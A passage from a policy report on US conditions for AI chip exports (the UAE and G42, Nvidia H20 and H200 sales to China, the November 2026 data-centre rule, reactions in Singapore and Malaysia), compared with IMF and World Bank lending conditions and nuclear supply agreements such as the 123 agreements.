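For these reasons, the UAE is a poor model for other chip buyers. A country with no part in American strategy towards Iran could accept the same security terms and get much less in return. The July decision is also weak evidence that the security terms had made Emirati companies more careful, because the US government had many other reasons to be generous.

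The clause that requires G42 and Core42 to become US companies, or apply again by April 2027, is harder for Abu Dhabi to accept. The UAE has presented G42 as proof that a company from outside America and China can compete in advanced AI, and selling control to Americans would undermine that claim. EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg report that G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. In its public reply to the clause, G42 pointed to its American shareholders and partnerships and said it would comply with all applicable requirements.

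June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its current status without restructuring G42. She told EnterpriseAM that Washington will leave the requirement vague while it has a commercial interest in the arrangement and sees no sign of risk. If she is right, G42 can avoid an open refusal by continuing to invest in America, applying for renewal and hoping that officials don't insist on restructuring. This quiet resistance comes from the wish to own a national champion. The UAE has given little public sign of objecting to the security or financial terms.

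### The proposal to extend the Gulf terms

In March 2026, American officials were considering similar demands for foreign buyers of large numbers of chips, The Business Times reported. A general rule like this would have applied to governments with much less money than Abu Dhabi, and the example above suggests that some could not have paid even if they had wanted to.

The proposal doesn't appear to have become a general rule. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Holland & Knight lists an investment requirement among the main changes BIS made in November 2026. The new rule instead relies on licences, reports and checks on customers. Investment can still help a country in negotiations, as the Commerce Department's reasons for favouring the UAE show, but there is no published amount that other buyers must invest.

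The November rule does favour American companies in another way, by exempting them from the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. A host government that wants data centres quickly therefore has a reason to prefer an American owner, even though Washington has not asked that government to invest any money.

### H20 and H200 sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to meet the 2023 export limits. The Trump administration stopped sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence. It said in July that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

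On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia said the chip had no backdoor. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it, especially for government work.

The regulator had not shown that a backdoor existed, but it had some reason to ask. Members of Congress had proposed that exporters build location tracking into advanced chips to expose smuggling. Washington takes G42's offer to track its chips as a sign of good faith, but a Chinese official could see the same technology as a way for a hostile government to monitor Chinese data centres. Some recipients may therefore be less willing to accept a condition that makes cheating easier to detect.

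American officials made matters worse by explaining their purpose in public, which gave Chinese buyers a strong argument for buying from Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in a television interview that July that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, and that it was not selling China its best chips.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. BIS set out most of the terms in January 2026.

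| Condition | How it affects the sale |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent payment to the US government | Raises the price or reduces Nvidia's profit |
| Testing by an independent laboratory in the United States | Adds a stop on the way from the factory in Taiwan |
| Sales to China of no more than half the US volume of the same product | Limits the quantity whatever buyers will pay |
| No military use, and checks on customers and remote users | Requires buyers to reveal how they use the chips and who else can reach them |

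The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips from Taiwan that enter the United States for testing are imports, so the government can collect the payment as a tariff.

Chinese officials reportedly told customs agents in January 2026 that the H200 was not allowed into the country, and told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, they reportedly gave several large companies conditional permission to order some. Nvidia therefore needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments for each sale.

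This helps explain why US officials have described H200 exports as "minimal" even though reported approvals cover nearly 900,000 chips. An export licence only permits a sale. After the US government grants one, a Chinese company still has to place an order and get its own government's consent, and the chips must pass through the American laboratory. The licence can remain valid for years while this happens, or the buyer may never use it.

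Nvidia also distinguished between licences and deliveries. In February 2026 it told investors that it had licences to sell small amounts of H200s to particular Chinese customers, but had not earned any revenue from those licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in. This shows that licences are a poor measure of deliveries, though it was early in the program and doesn't establish how many chips arrived later in the year. Adding 900,000 approved chips to an estimate of China's computing power could mean counting hundreds of thousands that never left Taiwan.

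Price was probably not the main obstacle. Chinese companies have gone to a lot of trouble to smuggle restricted chips or rent them abroad, which suggests many would have paid an extra 25 per cent for a legal supply. The checks on users are more intrusive than the extra charge, and both companies and officials had reasons to dislike them.

But Beijing has also discouraged purchases when no such terms applied. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told major companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China that needed no American licence. This looks more like support for Huawei and other Chinese chip makers than a reaction to American conditions. If the government wants to create demand for domestic chips, easier terms for the H200 would have increased sales only as far as Beijing allowed.

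Chinese companies and their government had different interests in US chips. A company that needs to train a model this year loses by waiting for Huawei to catch up. The government may accept that loss because every order for Huawei helps build an industry that US officials cannot cut off. A provider that considers only Chinese developers' demand for its chips will overestimate how many it can sell and how much it can demand in return.

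### China's reaction to the November 2026 rule

On 17 November 2026, China's foreign ministry called the data-centre rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for attempts by the US to apply its laws in other countries. The ministry complained that Washington was interfering in China's trade with third countries and going against understandings between the two governments.

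The commerce ministry went slightly further, urging the United States to settle the matter through consultation and promising countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (quoted in Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be.

Beijing had a reason to hold back, because Trump was arriving in Shenzhen the next day for his third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping. Xi broke with his usual practice and greeted him at the airport. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's published account of the meeting did not mention chips. Trump said in an interview that week that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

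China could do real damage by restricting mineral exports. It had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons, but the suspension was due to expire later in November. It could also bring back controls on rare earths, though that would wreck the trade truce between the two countries. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks Beijing would rather negotiate with friendlier members of the US administration to prevent further controls. She believes Chinese officials attribute the latest restrictions to a split in Washington.

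There is some evidence of such a split. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, and WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. A recipient that believes its opponents are divided can wait for the rule to weaken. But waiting also carries risks for Beijing, because Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November and one analyst told CNA that he now has less room to deliver what he promises.

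China has publicly criticised the November rule mainly as unfair and intrusive. The rule does single out Chinese companies, wherever they operate, and it requires foreign data centres to investigate who owns their customers. But it also blocks Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, which they plainly wanted to do. Beijing itself kept many H200 chips out of China, but companies had been using rented American hardware without importing it, and the rule threatened work that was already under way.

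### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to affected companies. It asked for "trusted access" for legitimate Singapore businesses and did not criticise the rule. In a joint statement quoted in The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, two ministries said they did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. Within days, Singapore and the US agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

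In effect, Singapore was asking for a better category, similar to the one the UAE had received in July. It has a reasonable case, since leading American AI companies have offices there and its own authorities are investigating the cloud company Megaspeed. Its home affairs ministry also complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the server maker Super Micro, as The Straits Times' *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions* reports. BIS considers cooperation with investigations when it decides on licences, and Singapore could fairly reply that the US should cooperate too.

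Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with the US rule on AI chips and said it would give investors "clear direction". He also asked Washington to explain how the licences would work and what operators could provide to third parties, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He planned to inform all of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects once he had the answers.

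Johari was less willing to accept American suspicions that tenants had already re-exported chips illegally. He said Malaysia had received no evidence of this, and wanted to see shipping documents before acting. Malaysia has nonetheless promised to tell operators not to host or serve the firms on the American blacklist, and The Vanguard USA reports that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If Malaysia enforces those disclosures, investigators will find it easier to notice missing chips.

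Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion of the 350.4 billion ringgit of investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about 35 per cent. The bank CIMB expects Malaysia to suffer more than its neighbours, but its worst case, reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, is a loss of 0.19 percentage points of growth in 2027. That case assumes that data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and that a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the latest quarter, so it can absorb that loss more easily than the import restrictions the Commerce Department has threatened.

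Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that Western companies dominate the country's large-scale data centres and mostly use the capacity themselves. The exemption for American companies may have softened the government's resistance, because the largest investors benefit from it.

Singapore and Malaysia want their own AI industries as much as China does. That ambition led Beijing to discourage purchases of American chips, but it gives Singapore and Malaysia a reason to cooperate with the United States, because their industries depend on American chips and customers and neither country has an equivalent of Huawei to protect.

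A minister loses little by promising compliance, but a local operator whose main tenant is Chinese may have to give up most of its revenue to keep that promise. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies exposed to data-centre construction, each fell by nearly 20 per cent, and shares in YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, fell by almost 10 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and operators that already serve large Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. Those who object may use the comment period to lobby for a higher threshold, though any who intend to evade the rule have no reason to comment.

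## What strict conditions did in international lending and nuclear supply

It is too early to tell whether the November 2026 rule on data centres will make recipients resist or cheat, but international lending and nuclear supply have much longer records. In both fields, governments have accepted demanding conditions, broken them, held out for better ones and looked for other lenders or suppliers.

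### How lenders tie money to policy

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency. The World Bank mostly finances development, but it has also made structural adjustment loans, which support a government while it reforms its economy. *Do IMF and World Bank Programs Induce Government Crises* (Dreher and Gassebner, 2012) describes the usual terms. The IMF asks governments to restrain spending and credit, devalue their currencies and cut subsidies. The World Bank also often asks them to cut subsidies, or to end policies that distort prices.

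The IMF normally pays out its loans in instalments. Before each one, its staff check whether the borrowing government has kept its promises. If it hasn't, the IMF can excuse the lapse or withhold the money. This is more like leasing computing capacity than selling chips, because the provider can stop before the recipient has everything it wants.

The IMF has had written guidelines on conditions since 1968, and the current ones date from 2002, according to its *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025). The IMF's principle of "parsimony" is that conditions should be few and focused on restoring stability. Dawn's *The lender that governs*, an opinion piece from Pakistan, criticizes the IMF for not following this principle, citing its insistence that electricity and gas prices cover the full cost of supply. A government may find that condition hard to keep because almost every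 household notices a higher bill.

### Loans and government crises

Dreher and Gassebner tested whether these programmes endanger the governments that sign them, using annual data on up to 132 developing countries from 1970 to 2002. They looked for major government crises, meaning any fast-moving situation that threatens to bring down the regime, except a revolt aimed at overthrowing it. They counted a programme if it ran for at least five months of the year. A country could have only one of the IMF programmes they studied at a time, but Argentina had seven World Bank adjustment programmes at once in 1998 and 1999.

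On average, World Bank programmes made a crisis significantly more likely. Programmes from either lender became more dangerous for a government if they continued after the economy improved. Programmes that a government inherited from its predecessor had no effect.

Dreher and Gassebner offer two explanations. The loan's terms may hurt people enough to threaten the government, or taking the loan may make the government look incompetent. In a deep slump, voters accept that any government would need help, but in better times they may think only a bad one would. Voters can't blame a new government for a loan it didn't request. But a new government may do less to carry out its predecessor's promises, so an inherited programme may cause less hardship. The result fits both explanations.

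If voters judge governments this way, resistance to a condition depends partly on who seems responsible for it. Malaysia's government did not choose the US rule on data centres, so Malaysians have less reason to blame it for the consequences. A government that signs an agreement on chips has chosen to accept the terms, so it may find them harder to defend.

Conditions can also help a government do what it already wants to do. In 1998 Brazil's president, Fernando Henrique Cardoso, negotiated an IMF programme even though the country had ample foreign reserves. He wanted to restructure the budget, and the programme helped him overcome opposition, some of it from his own coalition. Conditions often help finance ministers in the same way when their colleagues want to spend more. A provider's condition might strengthen an AI developer's safety staff against colleagues who want to release a model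 sooner, though nobody seems to have studied this.

### Borrowers already in trouble

Countries in trouble are more likely both to borrow and to have political crises, so the effect of the loans is hard to isolate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 countries are in a slump and each has a 30 per cent chance of a government crisis, while another 100 are doing well and each has a 10 per cent chance. A lender makes loans to 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, and the loans have no political effect. On average, 26 of the 100 borrowers will have a crisis, compared with 14 of the 100 countries that didn't borrow. A researcher who ignored the slump would wrongly conclude that the loans nearly doubled the risk. Strict conditions can look harmful for the same reason if lenders demand more from countries in worse shape.

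Dreher and Gassebner partly address this problem by comparing each country with itself in other years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as weak institutions, but it means that only countries that had a crisis in some years but not others contribute to the estimate. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of temporary slumps, so the result also depends on how well they measure whatever leads to both loans and crises.

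They argue that any remaining bias probably makes the programmes look safer than they are, because governments that foresee a crisis avoid signing and lenders avoid unstable governments. That is plausible, but a currency collapse that sends a government to the IMF may also turn people against that government, which would make the programmes look more dangerous than they are. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

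The evidence against the World Bank's programmes is more consistent than the evidence against the IMF's. In an early draft covering 104 countries, Dreher, Gassebner and Jong-A-Pin found that past World Bank loans raised the risk of a crisis, while the IMF did not seem to affect it. In Dreher and Gassebner's 2008 version, the World Bank's effect persisted when they changed the control variables, but the IMF's depended partly on how they set up the analysis. The three versions use much of the same data, so their agreement about the World Bank is not independent confirmation.

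The published study also counts programmes rather than conditions. Dreher and Gassebner had no direct measure of pressure on the borrower, and loan size is a poor substitute. They cite research that found larger IMF loans come with fewer conditions, perhaps because a government with more money can compensate the groups that lose from reform. Their study is therefore evidence that being under a programme can endanger a government, but not that more conditions increase the danger.

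A comparison of strict and lenient programmes would also have to account for favouritism. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* reports that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans on less stringent terms. If those countries have fewer crises, the reason may be their allies' help rather than the loan terms. Researchers who study chip exports will have the same difficulty with the UAE, which received easier terms and also has close military ties.

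The IMF's own *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) covers programmes from September 2011 to the end of 2017, and notes that the borrowers had long-standing structural problems and faced a weak world economy. This raises the selection problem again, because a programme that failed in those years might have failed on any terms. A review of borrowers' performance cannot by itself establish how they would have done under easier terms.

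The IMF's next review of conditionality, the first since the pandemic, was open for public comment until 30 April 2026 (IMF, 2026). Some outsiders doubt that it will change much. *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (2026), by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for IMF reform, describes a meeting that April where researchers and civil-society representatives questioned whether the IMF was learning from its experience.

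### Civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections

Nuclear suppliers generally offer civilian technology to countries that promise not to use it for weapons and let inspectors check. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States adds its own terms through "123 agreements", named after Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act. A country must sign one before American companies can sell it reactors or fuel.

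The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, lists nine conditions for these agreements. For example, the recipient must keep supplied material under inspection permanently and get American consent before enriching or reprocessing it. The United States can demand its supplies back if the recipient breaks its inspection agreement or uses material from the deal in a nuclear explosion.

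Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can make both fuel for most power reactors, which is below 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium, which is about 90 per cent. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel, and plutonium can also be used in weapons.

India's first nuclear test showed that earlier supply terms were weak. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers did not require international inspections. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and used plutonium from CIRUS in an underground explosion in May 1974. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise.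 Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The original terms had not settled whether "peaceful purposes" excluded all nuclear explosions, so they left open whether India's conduct was evasion, which breaks the terms, or avoidance, which stays within them.

The test led suppliers to tighten their conditions. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate exports, and in 1978 the US Congress began to require that countries without recognised nuclear weapons open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, not only those that used American goods. India refused, built most of its later reactors itself, and tested weapons again in 1998. The condition restricted India's access to foreign technology for about 30 years but did not make it give up its weapons. The United States then made an exception for India and completed a nuclear agreement with it in 2008. The Bush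 administration had argued that the agreement would lead to reactor sales, but the Arms Control Association says no American company has sold India a reactor since.

Inspecting every declared facility can still miss a secret one. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons at undeclared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets its inspectors visit more kinds of site at short notice and seek access to suspected undeclared ones. 144 countries have ratified it. Checking only the compute that a government has granted to a laboratory has much the same weakness as inspections before the protocol, because it misses the laboratory's other machines.

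### Fuhrmann and his critics

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that India's case was part of a pattern. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a security threat. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. In his view, civilian help makes a weapons programme easier, and so more tempting when a government feels threatened.

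Several critics replied to Fuhrmann the next year. One problem with his conclusion is that governments that already want weapons have a reason to seek civilian nuclear help, so the help may not have caused their weapons programmes. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued that sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing, matters more than civilian cooperation in general.

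In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without such programmes. He accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. But it also makes a secret weapons effort more likely to be discovered, and a country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. In the earlier notation, civilian supply raises both *p*, the chance of detection, and *L*, the loss if caught. Miller's and Fuhrmann's findings could both be correct, because Fuhrmann studied agreements, which a country can sign without building a power reactor.

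If Miller is right, a supplier that withholds technology can lose some of its influence, because a recipient with no foreign supply can't be threatened with losing it. This is a reason to prefer conditional access to a ban, but only if the supplier can detect a breach and is willing to act on it. However, Fuhrmann's result suggests that recipients keep some benefits after access ends. Scientists keep their training if the supplier leaves, just as engineers who learn to train large models on rented chips keep their skills when the lease ends.

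### The promise not to enrich or reprocess

In 2009 the UAE accepted a stricter condition than US law requires. It promised not to enrich or reprocess any nuclear material, even material from other suppliers, and the United States can end cooperation if the UAE breaks this promise. American officials later called this condition the "gold standard" and asked other countries to accept it.

The UAE had good reasons to agree. According to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026), it bought its reactors from South Korea, but they contained a lot of American technology, so it needed an agreement with the United States anyway. It also had no enrichment industry to close. According to Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), the UAE had an assurance that its terms would be no less favourable than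 those of other countries in the Middle East, and it could ask to renegotiate if a neighbour got a better deal.

Other governments were less willing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Negotiating Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2012) reported that an American debate over how to limit enrichment and reprocessing was holding up talks. The United States was then negotiating with Jordan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Vietnam. The four countries ended up in quite different positions.

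| Country | Position on the no-enrichment condition | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Accepted a binding ban in 2009 | Built Korean reactors containing American technology |
| Vietnam | Renounced enrichment only in a preamble that is not legally binding | Got a US agreement |
| South Korea | Kept the possibility of enriching with US consent | US dropped its opposition in November 2025 |
| Jordan | Resisted the US demand | Agreed in 2015 to buy Russian reactors, then cancelled |
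| Saudi Arabia | Refused for more than a decade | Signed a US agreement in 2026 that may allow enrichment |

The same condition can demand much more of one country than of another. When the UAE promised not to enrich uranium, it gave up something it had little plan to do. Saudi Arabia wants to make reactor fuel from its own uranium, and its crown prince has said that the kingdom would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran built one. Whether a condition seems fair also matters. According to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, Saudi Arabia regards the UAE's promise as a voluntary exception that should not become the regional rule. It has also suggested that Arab states face a double standard, because the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich.

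Jordan found another supplier but did not get a reactor. The United States had insisted that Jordan follow the UAE's example and give up enrichment, the Stimson Center reports, though the NPT left it free to enrich. In 2015 Jordan agreed with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, to build a two-reactor plant for about $10 billion. Three years later it cancelled the plan because Russia wanted to raise money through commercial loans, according to Global Construction Review's *Jordan scraps $10bn Russian nuclear scheme*. The loans would have made the electricity too expensive, officials said in The Jordan Times' *Funding issues behind scrapping nuclear deal with Russia*. Jordan had also considered other vendors, so the American condition may not have been its main reason for choosing Russia.

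By 2024 Saudi Arabia had approved bidders from China, France, Russia and South Korea for its first two power reactors, but it has repeatedly extended the bidding. It could wait because it generates almost all its electricity from its own oil and gas. Waiting was an attractive alternative to accepting the United States' terms, even without a rival supplier, and the United States eventually changed them.

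### The US-Saudi agreement

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed their nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026. They will first study for two years whether uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and after another study to 20 per cent. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the first study doesn't support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years.

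Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. A separate agreement lets IAEA inspectors visit sites used for US-Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice, on top of the ordinary inspections the NPT requires. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the extra checks would not cover other nuclear facilities the kingdom may build. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi considers the arrangements satisfactory. They should help inspectors notice if someone diverts American material, but they seem much less suited to finding a secret plant, which was the problem in Iraq.

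The agreement had not taken effect by 4 December 2026. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported that it would take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it, and that Trump could veto their resolution. A close Senate vote was imminent. Trump has said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* reports that opponents plan to seek more restrictions once Democrats control Congress in January.

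Supporters of the deal argue that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to China or Russia, as the kingdom has long suggested it might. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, doubts that either would provide enrichment technology. Neither has done so yet, and Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, which it could not do if the customer made its own. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also opposes the deal, but its *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) argues that in the near term the kingdom is more likely to get enrichment from Russia or China than from the United States, because American companies have so little capacity to supply it. The Arms Control Association has stronger evidence about what Russia and China have done so far, but the two countries may have had less reason to offer the technology while the United States was also refusing.

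The concession may also weaken the UAE's promise, since Abu Dhabi can now ask for similar terms. An equal-treatment clause makes a strict condition easier to accept, but a provider that later makes an exception for one recipient may have to extend it to others. Compute providers could face the same problem without a formal clause. Singapore asked for "trusted access" to chips only months after the UAE won licence-free access.

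### Compute compared with loans and reactors

In nuclear supply, a recipient's response depended more on what it wanted the technology for than on how strict the wording was. The UAE accepted the most demanding term, while India refused full inspections, which most countries accepted. Neither the nuclear record nor the lending record shows that stricter conditions cause more resistance as a rule. A compute provider would need to know whether a safety condition merely adds paperwork or stops a recipient from building something it considers essential.

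Refusing a condition on chips usually hurts the buyer more than refusing one on reactors. Saudi Arabia could spend more than a decade negotiating because it had other sources of electricity, but an AI developer that waited that long would fall far behind. A frontier developer also wants better chips every few years, whereas a reactor can run for 60, so the developer has to keep dealing with its supplier. If it breaks a condition, the supplier can refuse its next order.

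The United States also has a stronger position in chips than in reactors. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the newest American reactors use vessels and steam generators made in South Korea. Countries that dislike American nuclear terms can get bids from several other suppliers, but few firms make the best AI chips.

Rented compute gives the provider even more control. Canada could end its cooperation with India, but it couldn't take back the plutonium. A cloud company can cut off a tenant within minutes, although the tenant may already have downloaded the model it trained. A condition on rented compute therefore has to take effect before training ends.

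Compute compares worst with nuclear supply on monitoring. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, and enrichment is a recognisable activity to ban, even if a small plant is easy to hide. Counting chips doesn't show whether their owner tests its models, and compute has no international inspectorate like the IAEA.

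## Whether viability can be judged before conditions are imposed

Saudi Arabia spent more than a decade rejecting a nuclear condition that the UAE had accepted in 2009. Knowing this in advance could have saved American negotiators a lot of time. A government or company that attaches conditions to compute would also like to know beforehand whether a recipient will accept them.

A condition is politically viable if the people who can block or repeal it will accept and keep it, and socially viable if the people it burdens will tolerate it. A condition can be one without the other. For example, Malaysia's trade minister has accepted the November 2026 rule, but local operators that depend on Chinese tenants may not tolerate it.

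A viable condition is also not necessarily useful. Developers will readily accept a safety condition that requires only what they already do, but it will change nothing.

### What makes a condition last

Bird, Mayer and Mourmouras (2005), in *The Viability of Economic Reform Programs Supported by the International Financial Institutions*, model a government that borrows from a lender such as the IMF and promises reforms in return. They set four requirements for a viable programme:

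- The government must gain at least as much political support by accepting the loan and reforming as by refusing both.
- Once it has the money, it must do at least as well by reforming as by breaking its promise.
- The public must be no worse off than it would have been without the loan, even if the economy does badly, or it may turn the government out.
- The lender must expect to get its money back.

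In the earlier notation, the first requirement is that complying beats refusing, and the second is that complying beats breaching. The third, which the earlier calculation left out, is that a condition must be bearable in bad years as well as on average.

In the model, a programme that meets the second and third requirements also meets the first. If the loan never leaves the public worse off, even a government that breaks its promise gains by taking the money, so almost any government will sign. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the government will carry out the reforms.

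An example with invented numbers shows how a viable programme can later fail. Suppose an industry that benefits from the current policy gives the government 14 units of political support, and will withdraw it if the government reforms. National income is 30 units higher in a good year than in a bad one, and each unit of income earns the government one unit of public support. Reform raises the chance of a good year from 40 to 80 per cent, which gains the government 12 units on average. That is less than the 14 it would lose, so it won't reform unaided. A loan that makes the economy 25 per cent more productive raises the gain to 15 units, which is enough if repayments are the same in good years and bad. But if reform turns out to raise the chance of a good year only to 70 per cent, the gain is 11.25 units and the government does better to abandon the reform.

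In that case the government meant to keep its promise. Bird (2003), in *The Implementation of IMF Programmes*, points out that other governments sign while planning to carry out only the easier parts. A lender that wants to predict failure therefore has to judge both how the economy will do and whether the government is sincere. Bird also thinks a government is more likely to abandon a programme if it expects to negotiate a better one afterwards.

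Both sides have a reason to exaggerate before they sign. Bird and colleagues explain that high growth forecasts make it easier to persuade the public and the lender's own board to support a programme. These forecasts also make it more likely that the results will disappoint people and that the programme will lose their support.

### How well researchers have predicted failed loans

The best-known attempt to predict which borrowers will reform is Dollar and Svensson's *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000). They studied World Bank loans that supported reforms between 1980 and 1995, and relied on the Bank's independent evaluation department to judge which reforms had succeeded. They then tried to explain the results using four political traits of the borrower: whether the government had been elected, how long it had been in power, how ethnically divided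 the country was, and how many government crises it had during the programme.

These political traits classified 75 per cent of 220 loans correctly. About 64 per cent of the loans succeeded, so predicting success every time would have been right for 64 per cent of them. The traits therefore added about 11 correct answers per hundred. Where failure is rarer, 75 per cent accuracy could be worse than always predicting success. Devpolicy's *New evidence on why some development projects fail* (2014) reports that 17 per cent of the World Bank's development projects failed in 2009–11, so always predicting success would have been right 83 per cent of the time.

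The 75 per cent also overstates what a lender could have known in advance. Dollar and Svensson fitted their model to the same loans they then classified, and models usually do worse on new cases. They also counted government crises during the programme, which nobody could have known about when the government signed.

They did apply the model to three later cases, the reforms that followed the Asian financial crisis of 1997. It predicted success for newly elected governments in South Korea and Thailand, and failure for President Suharto of Indonesia, an authoritarian leader who had been in power for more than 30 years. But they submitted the paper in November 1998, six months after Suharto fell. They also estimate that long tenure lowers the chance of success most at 15 to 21 years in power, and less after that, so it isn't clear that the model would have predicted failure in Indonesia without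 counting the crisis that brought Suharto down.

*What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues, 2003) examines 170 programmes approved between 1992 and 1998, of which 44 per cent broke down permanently. Programmes did worse where special interests were strong, governments were unstable or divided, and bureaucracies were inefficient. The number and type of conditions made no material difference, nor did the IMF's own efforts. Dollar and Svensson had found much the same at the World Bank, where successful loans had 45 conditions on average and failed ones had 44.

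Later researchers agree that domestic politics matters but disagree about which traits to look for. According to Bird's review, one study found that autocracies carried out IMF programmes more reliably, another found that democracies did, and Mourmouras and colleagues found no difference. A forecaster therefore can't tell from these studies whether being a democracy makes a country more or less likely to carry out a programme.

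Arpac, Bird and Mandilaras (2006), in *What Determines the Implementation of IMF Programs?*, used better data on "veto players", meaning parties whose votes a government needs to keep its majority. Programmes were more likely to break down where there were more of these parties, and less likely to where the economy traded a lot or the IMF lent more. The model was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for always predicting that a programme would continue. This table applies their results to 100 typical programmes.

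| | Model predicted it would continue | Model predicted a breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme continued | 49 | 11 | 60 |
| Programme broke down | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The predictions are somewhat informative. About 60 per cent of the programmes the model marked as likely to fail did fail, compared with a third of the others. But the model missed 24 of the 40 breakdowns, and a lender that refused every marked borrower would have turned away 11 whose programmes would have kept going. Arpac and colleagues say that their model can't predict individual programmes with confidence, and they think many break down for reasons specific to one country. One of the worst misses was Indonesia's 1997 programme, which the model predicted would continue.

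This score also comes from the programmes the researchers used to build the model. No published study seems to have fitted either model to earlier loans and then tested it on later ones.

Success also has no settled definition. Arpac and colleagues found that 60 per cent of lending programmes avoided a permanent breakdown, but borrowers received nearly all the money in 74 per cent of them. A government may stop drawing on a loan because it has broken its promises or because it no longer needs the money. Anyone who predicts whether a condition on compute will work should therefore say beforehand what would count as failure.

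Both studies also cover only governments that signed, so they can't show who would have refused. And the World Bank paid out almost all its loans in full, even when borrowers had not met the conditions. With so little penalty, whether borrowers comply depends largely on domestic politics. A recipient's politics might matter less if a chip supplier really would withhold the next shipment.

### Methods for assessing a single condition

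Statistical models need many similar cases, and there are not yet enough involving conditions on compute. A provider can instead study the condition it is considering and the people it would affect.

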